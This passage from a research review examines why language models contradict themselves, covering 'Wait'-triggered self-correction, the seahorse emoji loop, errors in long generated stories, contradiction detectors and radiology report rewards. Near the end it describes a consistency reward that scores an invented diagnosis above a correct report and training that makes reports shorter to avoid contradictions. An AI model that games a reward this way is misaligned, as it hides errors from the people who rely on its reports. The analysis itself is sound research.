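This effect may be partly because a response ending in "The answer is 3" looks finished, so the model is likely to stop, whereas it can't plausibly stop after "Wait". When the error is in the user's message, the model has to write a reply anyway. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of who wrote the error from the effect of where it appears in the conversation. The test sets also contain only errors, so the results don't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

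The word "Wait" works less well on some tasks. When Shi and colleagues swapped a picture and added a sentence beginning with "Wait" to the reasoning trace, most answers remained wrong. That task required the model to use a new image, whereas a model can redo arithmetic from the text.

Training also has a large effect on self-correction. Tsui counted words such as "wait", "but" and "however" in fine-tuning datasets. In five datasets of ordinary responses, the median example contained none. In two large collections of reasoning traces, the medians were 30 and 170, though such traces are also much longer. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces reduced its blind spot, the relative drop in accuracy when an error is in the model's own turn rather than the user's, by 76%. On school-level mathematics problems, the fine-tuned model was right 36.3% of the time after an error in its own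 turn and 55.6% after the same error in the user's. That is a blind spot of 35%, down from 97% before fine-tuning.

This training made the model more accurate after its own errors, while McKenzie and colleagues' fine-tuning only made the same base model restart more often. One likely reason is that McKenzie and colleagues kept steering the model during its second attempt, whereas Tsui only planted an erroneous sentence in the text.

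Tsui also looked for the difference inside two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Tsui averaged the activations at the end of the error in each condition and subtracted one average from the other, which gave a direction that separates the model's turn from the user's. Steering towards the user's side at that one position generally made corrections more common, and a direction computed on one test set worked on others. Adding "Wait" barely moved the activations along this direction, so the word must work mainly in some other way.

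The effect is much smaller for errors that models make themselves. Tsui collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, then presented them in a user's message. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The 64.5% blind spot therefore applies to planted errors, which are often much easier to recognise than a model's own.

The number of times a response corrects itself is weak evidence of how much the model's sources conflicted. Even for the same error, the rate of correction depends heavily on the model's training, on whose turn contains the error, and on whether the next word is "Wait". A model that keeps its first answer may have as much evidence against that answer as one that retracts it.

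### Reversals that never reach the text

Some reversals finish before the model writes anything. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied Huginn-0125, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that runs the same four layers repeatedly before it produces a word. Its developers trained it with varying numbers of passes, so its final layers can turn the state after any pass into a real prediction. These predictions are more trustworthy than a logit-lens readout from an ordinary model, whose final layers were not trained to decode intermediate states.

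Cui and Ye gave the model 260 multiple-choice questions with four options each and read its prediction after each of 30 passes. In one question, they told the model that starfish aren't fish and asked how starfish are classified. The model first favoured "fish", then switched to "echinoderm", the correct answer. The output alone would not show that it had first favoured "fish".

The researchers counted a reversal if one option led for at least three passes in a row, another later led for at least three, and the second was the final answer. This happened in 32% of cases. Predictions took 54% more passes to settle on the original questions than on versions where the researchers had replaced the wrong options with obviously unrelated ones.

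Accuracy was 34% higher in cases with a reversal than in the rest. The new answer was correct in 52% of reversals, so if the 34% is a relative difference, accuracy without a reversal was about 39%. The model was often wrong either way. The difference doesn't prove that reversing improves accuracy, because the questions that led to reversals may have differed from the others.

In 72% of reversals, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. Choosing among the three wrong options at random would give 33%. Plausibly, a loose association between words favours "fish" at first, and more specific knowledge then favours "echinoderm". Both would come from parametric memory, and Cui and Ye did not intervene to separate them. They also tested only one small model with an unusual design, so ordinary language models may not reverse in the same way.

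### The seahorse emoji

In September 2025, users found that asking ChatGPT for the seahorse emoji, which doesn't exist, could produce a long series of failed attempts. heise's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* describes how GPT-5 produced horses, unicorns and sea animals while switching between yes and no, and Claude did little better.

Theia Vogel, an independent researcher, wrote the best-known analysis of the seahorse emoji case. In a passage quoted in duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji*, Vogel suggests that models may have learned from the many people who believe the emoji exists, or may have generalised from the other sea animals that do have emojis. A formal proposal for a seahorse emoji failed in 2018.

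Vogel used the logit lens to study what happens next. Spicker (2026), in *The Model Has No Seahorse*, attributes the problem to a gap in the model's vocabulary, and *Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes a similar explanation by Brian Huang. The loop has four steps:

1. The model writes that the emoji exists, which makes the emoji itself the natural continuation.
2. Its layers build a vector in the residual stream that roughly combines "seahorse" and "emoji". For an animal that has an emoji, a vector built this way would lead to the right symbol.
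3. The output layer compares the vector with those of all the available tokens. None stands for a seahorse emoji, so a near match, such as a horse or a fish, gets the highest score.
4. The wrong emoji is now part of the text. The model continues from a sentence that promises a seahorse and shows something else, and "wait, no" becomes a likely continuation.

The first three steps explain the wrong emoji without any conflict between evidence sources. Nothing in the prompt or in memory supports a horse as the answer. The model's internal state represents a seahorse, but its vocabulary has no emoji for one. A conflict appears only at the fourth step, between the model's learned belief that a seahorse emoji exists and the emoji it has just written. The model keeps this belief after each rejection, so it tries again instead of concluding that the emoji doesn't exist.

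The fourth step is the least certain, because the logit lens shows what the model is about to write but not why the model then rejects it. The explanation is plausible because McKenzie and colleagues' unsteered runs show that reading unsuitable text can be enough to trigger a correction. One could test this directly by putting a wrong emoji at the start of a fresh response and checking whether the model rejects it just as often.

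Several later models answer correctly, but not reliably. Opper's AI Roundtable puts the same question to several models and records a vote and an explanation from each. In the poll *is there a seahorse emoji and if so show it*, Grok 4.20, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4 correctly answered that there is no seahorse emoji. Mistral Large offered a shark, an octopus and a blowfish, called each incorrect, and still insisted that the seahorse emoji exists. In another poll, *is there a seahorse emoji*, Grok 4.20 said that it exists and made up a code for it.

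In Opper's *Is there a seahorse emoji*, all six models voted yes. Claude Opus 4.5 presented a squid as the seahorse, wrote "Wait, let me reconsider", and concluded that there probably wasn't a seahorse emoji. It explicitly revised its answer in the explanation, but its vote remained "yes", so the response contradicts itself.

These polls can't show whether the loop has disappeared, because they record one answer per model and don't include the leading models of late 2026. A correct answer also doesn't mean the underlying mechanism has changed. Gemini answered correctly when heise asked it in 2025, and it mentioned the online discussions of the emoji. A model that has learned from such discussions that the emoji doesn't exist never reaches the second step.

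## Contradictions with other causes

A self-contradiction can arise without any disagreement between sources, as the first wrong emoji in the seahorse loop does. A model may fail to use what it wrote earlier, it may never have had a firm answer, or it may use one mechanism to state facts and another to judge them. Other responses look contradictory only because they report sources that disagree. Counting all of these as unresolved conflicts would overstate the evidence for the hypothesis.

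### Losing track of a long text

When a model writes a story, many of the facts exist only in the text it has already written. If a character has green eyes in chapter 4 and brown eyes in chapter 8, usually no document or picture supports either colour. Fiction therefore gives a rough idea of how often models contradict themselves with little outside evidence to cause a conflict.

*Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested more than twenty models and writing systems with 2,000 prompts asking for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Another model, o4-mini, searched each story for suspicious passages, compared them in pairs, and quoted those that conflicted. It sorted the errors into 19 subtypes under five categories: timeline and plot, characters, the story's world, factual details, and style.

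Only some of these subtypes are self-contradictions. One example is a patient named Michael Johnson in his file and Robert Wilson on his identity card. An iPhone in Victorian London contradicts history, and an abandoned subplot or a change of tone need not contradict anything. Some contradictions may be deliberate, as in a story with a surprise ending, and the checker can't distinguish these from mistakes.

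To test the checker, the researchers planted 1,000 errors in 200 stories. Two professional novelists each read the same stories and on average found fewer than a fifth of the planted errors. The checker found 55% of them, and 88% of the errors it reported were real. Because it missed nearly half of the planted errors, the rates below are probably too low.

| Model | Errors per 10,000 words | Errors per story | Average length in words |
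|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 0.113 | 0.09 | 9,050 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.305 | 0.16 | 5,584 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 0.37 | 8,929 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.541 | 0.15 | 3,724 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 0.09 | 1,241 |
| MiniMax-M1-80k | 3.447 | 0.38 | 1,442 |

Story length explains little of the difference in error counts between models. GPT-5 and GPT-4o made the same number of errors per story, although GPT-5's stories were seven times as long. MiniMax-M1 made four times as many errors as GPT-5 in stories less than a sixth as long.

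Within a model, errors increased roughly in proportion to story length. The counts followed a straight line closely for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (correlation 0.973) and more loosely for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.478). A straight line is a little surprising if models lose track as a text grows. A story with twice as many statements has about four times as many pairs that could clash, so if every pair carried the same risk, doubling the length would quadruple the errors. Proportional growth means that the risk per word stays about the same however much text comes before it.

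The positions of the errors don't suggest a steadily failing memory either. If memory kept getting worse, most contradictions should come near the end of the story. For six of the seven subtypes that Li and colleagues report in detail, they came on average 34% to 49% of the way through. But the checker may miss more errors late in a long story. The average distance between a fact and its contradiction was largest for geography, at 31% of the story, or about 2,800 words in a 9,000-word story. To show that distance causes errors, researchers would have to compare these distances with those between statements that agree.

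In most models, prompts that supplied only a minimal plot led to more errors per word than prompts with an opening, an outline or a fixed ending. If these contradictions came mainly from clashes between the prompt and the model's own text, the more detailed prompts should have led to more errors. But a model with a sparse prompt also has to invent more, so it has more to keep consistent.

Some errors about invented facts could still involve a weak conflict between the model's prior and the earlier text, because the prior may favour brown eyes or a common surname whatever the story has established.

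### No firm answer

A model that has never learned a fact may guess, and two guesses in the same response can differ. This is easy to confuse with a conflict between sources of evidence because the margin between the top two answers can be zero in both cases. In the invented numbers below, the two cases differ in entropy (last column), which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible answers.

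| State of the model | Probabilities | Margin between top two | Two independent answers differ | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm answer | One at 91%, nine at 1% | 4.5 | 17% | 0.7 bits |
| Two strong rivals | Two at 50% | 0 | 50% | 1.0 bits |
| No firm answer | Ten at 10% | 0 | 90% | 3.3 bits |

Independent answers disagree more often when a model is ignorant of a fact than when it has equally strong evidence for two answers. A high rate of contradiction is therefore poor evidence of a conflict between two strong candidate answers, such as the two universities in the biography experiments.

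Within one response, a model can copy its earlier answer instead of guessing again. It contradicts itself only if it fails to use that answer and then gives a different one. Suppose it fails to use the earlier answer 2% of the time. If ten answers are equally likely, it contradicts itself in 1.8% of cases. If its first answer had a probability of 91%, it does so in only 0.18%, because it would usually give the same answer again. The same lapse is ten times as likely to cause a contradiction when the model has only its earlier answer to rely on, which may be one reason why invented details contradict each other.

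Li and colleagues found some support for a link with uncertainty. In two Qwen3 models, the average entropy of the next token was 1.28 bits in passages containing errors, compared with 1.07 and 1.14 bits over whole stories. They conclude that these models don't make errors unknowingly. The difference doesn't establish this, because names, dates and numbers are hard to predict in any story, and passages with errors probably contain more of them. A better comparison would use passages that mention the same kinds of detail correctly. Average entropy also can't distinguish between two strong candidates and many weak ones, which requires the individual token probabilities.

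A model may have learned a fact that it fails to state. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes facts missing from a model from facts it has stored but fails to recall. The paper compared direct questions with reversed ones, which give the usual answer and ask for the subject, in 13 models. Among stored facts, reversing the question made much less difference when the model chose from a list than when it had to produce the answer. In nine of the models, the reversed multiple-choice questions were easier than the direct ones. A model whose guesses vary may therefore still have the fact stored and be able to pick it from a list.

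In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found a similar pattern in commercial models. They asked models including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash for stock index prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024, and separately asked them to judge correct and incorrect values. Where public coverage was thin, the models could neither state nor recognise the value. With more coverage they could recognise it but not state it, and with the most coverage they could do both. They did not fully reach this last stage for lottery numbers from any year. If a model mentions such a number twice in a response, it has little in memory to keep the two mentions consistent.

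### Separate mechanisms for stating and judging

Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, told MIT Technology Review in January 2026 that Claude uses different mechanisms to say what colour a banana is and to judge whether the statement "bananas are yellow" is true. He compared a model that contradicts itself to a book that praises pizza on page 5 and pasta on page 17, where it makes no sense to ask what the book really thinks. The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"* summarises the interview and adds that the mechanisms aren't connected.

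The published experiment supports a more modest claim. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" and to the same question with "red". They expected the model to recall the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question, but found no clear evidence of this. Instead, they found one group of attention heads that promotes "Yes" when the colour and the object fit together, and another that promotes "No" when they clash. Weakening the model's internal feature for yellow and adding the one for red changed its answer to the first question from yes to no.

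The same heads helped the model check that 18 + 5 = 23. The model seemed to use a feature for numbers that are five apart to check whether the second number should be 5. Again, there was no clear sign that it first worked out the sum.

Kamath and colleagues call their conclusion preliminary. In the banana case they traced only yes-or-no answers, so they did not compare the circuit behind those answers with the one that names a banana's colour. The checking heads also read information stored at the word "banana", which the model presumably needs for naming the colour too. Separate heads can share inputs, so calling them "not connected" is too strong. None of the responses contradicted itself.

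Arithmetic in small open models gives further evidence that models check results separately from calculating them. *The Validation Gap* (2025) identifies "consistency heads", which attend strongly when the digits of a calculated result match, or fail to match, the final answer. Heads that only compare two numbers in the text can miss an error when both numbers are wrong in the same way. Patching a few of these heads made all four tested models better at detecting such errors. A model that can calculate correctly can therefore still accept a wrong result.

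The training experiments of Davidson and colleagues provide the clearest case of a difference between models' ability to state facts and their ability to judge them. They taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as the name of a drug that cures an invented disease. Each fact appeared in ten differently worded sentences. The models learned to recognise the facts before they could state them. When training continued on unrelated facts, their ability to state the original ones collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly.

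The researchers then replaced the answer in every training sentence and continued training. When asked for the cure, the models gave the new drug and almost never the old one, but they accepted both when asked to judge each drug separately. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state. The new training text never stated that the old answer was wrong, and real-world updates often leave this out too.

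In one sense this is a knowledge conflict, because training left two incompatible facts in memory. But the two drugs don't compete when the model judges them, because the possible answers to "Is the old drug the cure?" are yes and no. A response could name the new drug and later confirm the old one because the question had changed, even if the first answer left no conflict unresolved. The second link of the hypothesis would then be false even though the response contradicted itself.

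This remains a prediction, because the researchers asked for each statement and judgement in a separate prompt. In a single response, the name of the new drug would already be in the text when the model judged the old one, so the model might reject the old one.

A model's verdict can also depend on the format it is asked for. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied models that grade text. Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. These verdicts barely conflict, since 3 is the middle of the scale, but larger gaps could arise in the same way.

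In five open models, the researchers traced which components contributed to ratings and which to yes-or-no labels. Both formats used a shared core of components in the middle and later layers, and separate components near the output turned the core's judgement into a number or a word. The same internal judgement could therefore produce a rating and a label that contradict each other.

When Feldhus and colleagues removed the shared core, the models could no longer judge text properly. In four of the five, this did no more damage to factual knowledge than removing an equal number of random components. But judgment and factual knowledge were far from completely separate. Removing the core lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on clinical questions from 78% to 48%, although random removal lowered it to 20%. Gemma-3-12B was the exception, as its accuracy fell from 79% to 18% when the core was removed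 but only to 56% with random removal.

This core doesn't seem to be the mechanism for judging facts, because Qwen2.5-7B distinguished true factual claims from false ones about as well without it (84%) as with it (81.5%). The experiment is therefore better evidence for separate output formats than for Batson's distinction between knowing that bananas are yellow and judging that statement true.

### Responses that report a disagreement

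A response such as "the photograph shows a cat, but the caption calls it a dog" reports a conflict between sources without asserting either claim, so, like a hedge, it isn't a self-contradiction. Studies of conflicting evidence usually have a category for such responses, but it doesn't always match the distinction between reporting a conflict and contradicting oneself.

Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *ECON*, gave two older models, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet, 120 questions with two documents that supported different answers. They sorted the responses into five main types:

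- The model points out the conflict and declines to answer.
- It points out the conflict and prefers the more reliable document.
- It points out the conflict and chooses using its own knowledge.
- It chooses one answer without a reasonable explanation.
- It combines the documents and treats both answers as acceptable.

Sonnet chose without a reasonable explanation in 23.7% of cases and Haiku in 38.1%, and a search for contradictions would miss those conflicts.

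The last type is harder to classify because it doesn't separate responses that contradict themselves from those that don't. It made up roughly 20% to 29% of responses, depending on the model and on whether it already favoured one of the answers. Cheng and colleagues consider this type relatively objective because it leaves the decision to the user. One of their questions asks who won *Britain's Next Top Model* in 2016, and the documents name two different women. A response that endorses both as the winner contradicts itself, while one that reports which document names whom does not. Both answers can also be right if the question is ambiguous, such as "Who was the president of the United States?"

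Piao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem with three sources in *Tri-PvP*. They gave five models 8,000 combinations of an image, a sound and a text, in which each source supported a different answer. Six of their eight response categories cover answers that match one or two of the sources, and a seventh covers answers that match none. The eighth, "no bias", includes responses that acknowledge the conflict, list all three sources without choosing, or decline to answer.

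"No bias" responses were most common when all three sources were written or spoken statements rather than photographs or natural sounds. Qwen2.5-Omni then gave such a response 60.1% of the time, compared with 11.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and 7.2% for Gemma 4. The label covers very different behaviour. Of Gemini's "no bias" responses, 84% listed all three sources and only 1% declined to answer, whereas 84% of Qwen's declined, often after describing the disagreement. Of Gemma's, 71% listed the sources but only 22% said that the sources disagreed.

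The judging rules used by Piao and colleagues also don't separate self-contradiction from reports of what each source contains. If a response says that the image shows a cat and the audio sounds like a sheep, they classify it as matching both the image and the audio. A response that calls the same animal a cat in one sentence and a sheep in the next would get the same label, so the rate for this category can't serve as a rate of self-contradiction.

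### Tests that separate the causes

Most of these causes can produce the same two contradictory sentences, so telling them apart requires changing the input, the question or the model's activations. The table gives a test for each cause and the result that would support it.

| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Unresolved conflict | Weaken one suspected source during the later sentence | The two statements agree, and an equal disturbance elsewhere has no such effect |
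| Losing track | Cut unrelated text between the statements | The contradiction disappears although every source is still present |
| No firm answer | Ask the question many times in separate prompts, in open and multiple-choice form | Open answers scatter widely, and the model can't recognise the right one |
| Separate stating and judging | In separate prompts, ask for the fact and ask whether each answer is true | The model reliably states one answer but accepts both |
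| Different output formats | Ask for the same verdict as a number and as a word, and compare the internal judgement | The verdict changes but the internal judgement doesn't |
| Faithful reporting | Check whether the response asserts either claim as its own | It attributes each claim to a source |

Reminding the model of its first statement would be a poor test of whether it had lost track of that statement. A reminder should help if it had, but repeating a claim also strengthens it in an ordinary conflict between sources. Cutting filler text is a better test, but it can also change the balance between two sources, since a passage about plant cells in the capital-city experiments changed how often models followed the false sentence. Researchers would need to check that the same cut doesn't change the model's choice when both sources appear close together.

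A trained habit of writing "wait" also complicates the tests, because it can start a reversal when the evidence hasn't changed. Running each test with and without the word would show how much of the effect depends on it.

A contradiction can also have more than one cause. A weak prior for brown eyes might affect a story only after the model has stopped using an earlier sentence that gives the character green eyes. Weakening the prior would then remove the contradiction, and so would cutting the chapters between that sentence and the mention of brown eyes. Neither test alone would show that the contradiction depended on both the prior and the model's failure to use the earlier sentence.

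## Contradictions as a warning of an unreliable response

If two statements in a response cannot both be true, at least one is false, whether the cause was a conflict between sources, a guess or a lost detail. A contradiction can therefore be a useful warning to someone deciding whether to trust the response, even when it is poor evidence about what happened inside the model. But it doesn't show which statement is false, and the final answer may still be right, as it often was after a planted arithmetic error. The warning's value also depends on how reliably software can find contradictions and on how many wrong responses contain one.

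### Finding contradictions in text

A simple detector splits the response into sentences or short claims and compares them in pairs. A language model can judge each pair, or an entailment model can, which is a classifier that estimates the probability that the first text implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The detector then has to exclude pairs in which the response withdrew one of the claims.

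A detector that receives only pairs of statements can't easily exclude withdrawn claims. "The signs point left" and "the signs point right" contradict each other in isolation, but "no, that's wrong" may appear between them in the response, or one may be introduced as a supposition. Either the software has to supply the surrounding text with each pair, or a judge has to read the whole response.

Comparing every pair also multiplies the detector's mistakes. A response with n sentences has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 20 sentences make 190. Suppose an entailment model wrongly reports a contradiction in 1% of consistent pairs, and that these errors are independent. The chance that it flags a response with no contradictions is then

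1 − 0.99¹⁹⁰ ≈ 85%

The table shows how this chance grows with the length of the response.

| Sentences | Pairs | False alarms at 1% error per pair | False alarms at 0.1% error per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 45 | 36% | 4% |
| 20 | 190 | 85% | 17% |
| 40 | 780 | >99.9% | 54% |

To flag only 5% of consistent 20-sentence responses, the classifier could misjudge no more than about one pair in 3,700. Real errors are correlated, because a classifier that misreads one sentence will probably misjudge several of the 19 pairs that contain it. This concentrates the false alarms in fewer responses, so the real rate would be lower than 85%, but it would still rise with length.

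Software can make fewer comparisons by skipping pairs that don't mention the same object or quantity, but it may then miss a contradiction that involves a pronoun or an implication. PINC avoids pairwise comparison by having a small language model read the whole trace.

### An early detector

Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, built one of the earlier systems of this kind. They had GPT-4, ChatGPT and two open models write encyclopedia-style descriptions of 30 subjects, three times each. Their method then had three steps:

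1. **Trigger.** A small program extracts a fact from each sentence, such as "he – was born – in 1955". The software deletes the last part and asks the same model to write the sentence again, given only the text that came before it and the gap to fill.
2. **Detect.** A second model, the analyser, reads both versions, explains whether they contradict each other, and answers yes or no.
3. **Revise.** If the answer is yes, the analyser rewrites the original sentence without the disputed detail.

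In one description, ChatGPT wrote that the computer scientist William T. Freeman was born in the United States on August 15, 1955. On the second attempt, it gave the year as 1960. The revised sentence gave only his country of birth, which was a good choice because Wikipedia lists his birth year as 1957.

The method produced contradictions for 15.7% of GPT-4's sentences and up to 22.9% for the weakest model, Vicuna-13B. In 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictory pairs, both sentences were false, so a reader usually could not have found a correct statement by choosing between them. As the analyser, ChatGPT detected contradictions with an F1 score of 79% to 84%. However, checking a description used 79 times as many tokens as writing it.

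The model wrote both sentences in each pair for the same position in the text, and a reader would see only the first. The first sentence was not in the prompt when the model wrote the second, so the model could not copy it. Despite the paper's title, the rates therefore measure how often a second attempt disagrees with the first, not how often a model contradicts itself within one response. Mündler and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave contradictions between different positions to later work.

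### How well newer models find contradictions

ContraDoc, a 2024 test set, comes closer to the real task. It contains 449 documents with a planted contradiction and 442 without one. The documents are news articles, Wikipedia pages and stories, and they average about 38 sentences.

In *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well GPT-4o detects inconsistencies in documents, using several prompting methods. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) later used the same documents to compare OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol with five decision models. Decision models choose from a fixed list of verdicts and return a probability for each, instead of writing text. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to the contradictory and the consistent documents.

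| Detector | Contradictions missed | False alarms | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, asked once | 24% | 40% | 68.2% |
| GPT-4o, majority of several answers | 21% | 30% | 74.5% |
| GPT-4o, asked to review its answer | 33% | 14% | 76.3% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 31% | 13% | 77.7% |
| pplx-decider (decision model) | 45% | 5% | 75.0% |
| jev (decision model) | 49% | 14% | 68.5% |
| clef (decision model) | 73% | 1% | 62.9% |

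GPT-6 Sol did barely better than the much older GPT-4o when GPT-4o reviewed its own answer. The comparison may be unfair because Liu and colleagues had GPT-6 Sol return a verdict without any explanation, and it might do better if allowed to reason.

GPT-6 Sol's detection rate varied widely by type of contradiction. It found 93% of the ContraDoc contradictions made by inserting a new sentence, but only 53% of those made by replacing an existing one. Replacing a sentence removes the original, which leaves less text that openly disagrees with the new one. The model found 90% of contradictions involving negation or numbers and 40% of those involving opinions or emotions.

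Even when GPT-4o correctly flagged a document as contradictory, the sentences it quoted as evidence included the planted one only 70% of the time. It also quoted about two sentences on average when it wrongly flagged a consistent document, so a quotation doesn't prove that there is a contradiction. Tan and colleagues raised the 70% to 76% by repeatedly deleting the sentences GPT-4o had flagged and asking it again until it found nothing more, then having it filter the collected list.

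ContraDoc is also unrealistic because half of its documents contain a contradiction. The judge in *Beyond Correctness* found contradictions in only 2.74% of final responses. At that rate, a detector with GPT-6 Sol's error rates would be right about 13% of the time when it flagged a response. On reasoning traces, 42% of which contain a contradiction, it would be right 79% of the time. Both figures are rough because ContraDoc's documents are not model outputs and people planted the contradictions in them. Still, they show why a detector that works on traces could be nearly useless on final responses.

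Raising the confidence required for a flag would not necessarily solve this. Across the five kinds of hallucination that Liu and colleagues tested, GPT-6 Sol output a confidence of at least 90% for 88% of its decisions, and those decisions included 69% of its errors.

They also tested the judges on 755 examples of step-by-step reasoning. GPT-6 Sol missed 63% of the 89 examples that annotators had marked as contradictory. Its balanced accuracy was 84% on school-level mathematics but close to chance on two of the other three sources. The annotators' label also covered incoherent reasoning, so some of the examples it missed may not have contained contradictions.

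Checking a document for contradictions is cheap. Checking for contradictions in documents and reasoning together cost about $2.70 per thousand items with GPT-6 Sol and less than two cents with pplx-decider.

### Disagreement across samples

A detector can also compare a response with other responses to the same prompt. SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, does this without access to the model's internals. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, used a version based on an entailment model, with the score

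s = maxⱼ (1/K) Σₖ P(sample k contradicts sentence j)

where K is the number of extra samples. The entailment model compares each sentence of the original response with every sample and averages the probabilities of contradiction. The highest average becomes the score for the whole response. Suppose five samples contradict the sentence "He was born in 1955" with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8, for an average of 0.72. If the averages for the other sentences are below 0.1, the response scores 0.72.

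Li and colleagues tested this and 15 other methods on 17 datasets, using responses from two Llama 3 and two Qwen3 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini compared each response with reference answers and labelled it correct or hallucinated. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the four models for three of the methods. The second, perplexity, measures how low a probability the model assigned to the words of its original response. The third, SAPLMA, is a probe the researchers trained on labelled responses from each dataset.

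| Task | SelfCheckGPT, entailment version | Perplexity | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.63–0.74 | 0.67–0.76 | 0.74–0.81 |
| Answers from retrieved documents | 0.61–0.71 | 0.62–0.74 | 0.70–0.78 |
| Mathematics | 0.61–0.81 | 0.63–0.78 | 0.75–0.83 |
| Summaries | 0.59–0.70 | 0.54–0.64 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Code | 0.55–0.63 | 0.54–0.68 | 0.60–0.73 |
| Science problems | 0.50–0.56 | 0.51–0.65 | 0.70–0.79 |

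Perplexity was more accurate than SelfCheckGPT on question answering in all four models, and it required only the original response, while SelfCheckGPT needed five extra responses per question. SelfCheckGPT was better on summaries but close to guessing on science problems.

The weakest results may look better than they should. Many of the AUROCs in the main results are only just above 0.5, and chance should have put some below it, but none are. This pattern would occur if the benchmark reversed any score that ranked responses the wrong way round.

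The entailment version of SelfCheckGPT scores a response by its highest-scoring sentence, so longer responses are more likely to cause false alarms. If each sentence in a correct response independently has a 5% chance of scoring above the threshold, a 20-sentence response has a 64% chance of a false alarm.

Checking for contradictions within a response and comparing several responses miss different errors. Suppose a model gives the same wrong birth year in 90% of its responses. A response that mentions the year once can't contradict itself about it, and a response that mentions it twice will often repeat the first mention. Five new samples have a 41% chance of including at least one different year (1 − 0.9⁵). If the model gives the wrong year 99% of the time, that chance falls to 5%. Neither method detects an error that appears in every sample.

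Checking a response for contradictions and comparing several samples also produce different false alarms. A real contradiction guarantees that the response contains a false statement. When two samples disagree, the error may be in the one the user never saw. Samples can also differ without any error. Ten stories from one prompt may give the main character ten different eye colours, but only a story that gives the character two is inconsistent. Comparing samples is therefore of little use for invented details, but checking within a single response still works.

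| Warning | Extra cost | Errors it misses | Typical false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction within the response | One reading by a judge | Errors that the response states once or repeats consistently | Misread pairs and withdrawn claims |
| Disagreement across samples | Several more responses and many comparisons | Errors that recur in every sample | Wrong samples and harmless differences |
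| Low token probabilities | Very little, but requires access to the probabilities | Errors to which the model gives a high probability | Correct statements in unusual words |

A conflict probe is another option, but it requires access to the model's activations, and the one trained on reasoning traces raised many false alarms. None of these studies tested both contradictions within a response and disagreement across samples on the same responses, so it is unclear how much either signal would add to the other.

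### Chest X-ray reports

Radiology is a useful test case because a report describes the image and then draws a diagnosis from it, so the two parts can contradict each other. Three recent studies used MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of chest X-rays with radiologists' reports.

In *Semantic Consistency-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Factuality in Radiology Report Generation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used semantic consistency to score the uncertainty of generated reports. Rejecting the 20% of reports with the highest uncertainty raised factuality scores by 10%. If that is a relative increase, the method picked out reports that scored about 40% below the average.

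Their sentence-level score identified the least accurate sentence in a report 82.9% of the time. This helps a radiologist decide which sentence to check first, but not whether the report needs checking, because every report has a least accurate sentence, even if all of its sentences are nearly right.

*Aligning Findings with Diagnosis* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tried to prevent contradictions through training. The model writes its findings as ordinary text and then fills in 14 labels, such as pneumonia or fracture. A separate program, CheXbert, converts the written findings into the same 14 labels. During training, the model gets 2 points for each label that both versions mark as present and 1 point for each that both mark as absent, and it loses 0.3 points for each mismatch. Its consistency reward is the average over all the labels.

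On its own, this reward can score a false report above a correct one. A report that correctly marks all 14 conditions as absent in both places earns 1.00, but one that invents the same condition in both places earns 15/14, or about 1.07. The researchers added separate rewards for matching the labels from the radiologist's report, which outweigh this advantage about tenfold.

The findings and labels agreed with an F1 score of 92.2% when the model was trained with all the rewards, and 75.7% when the consistency reward was left out. Zhao and colleagues take this as proof that the reward is essential, but the model had already reached 89.1% before this stage of training. The run without the reward also did much worse on diagnosis and on similarity to the radiologists' wording, so its training may have gone wrong more generally.

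More importantly, agreement has little to do with accuracy. Another model in the comparison, LLaVA-1.5, had an agreement score of 90.1%, but its labels scored only 25.6% against the labels from the radiologists' reports. The fully trained model scored 92.2% and 37.4% on the same measures. In both cases, most of the diagnostic errors must have been consistent with the written findings, so a search for contradictions would have missed them.

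Training also made the reports much shorter than the radiologists' own, which Zhao and colleagues call "length collapse". A shorter report has fewer statements that can conflict. Because a model can avoid contradictions by writing less or by repeating the same mistake, rewarding consistency can make contradictions a less reliable warning while leaving many of the errors in place.

### Length as a competing explanation

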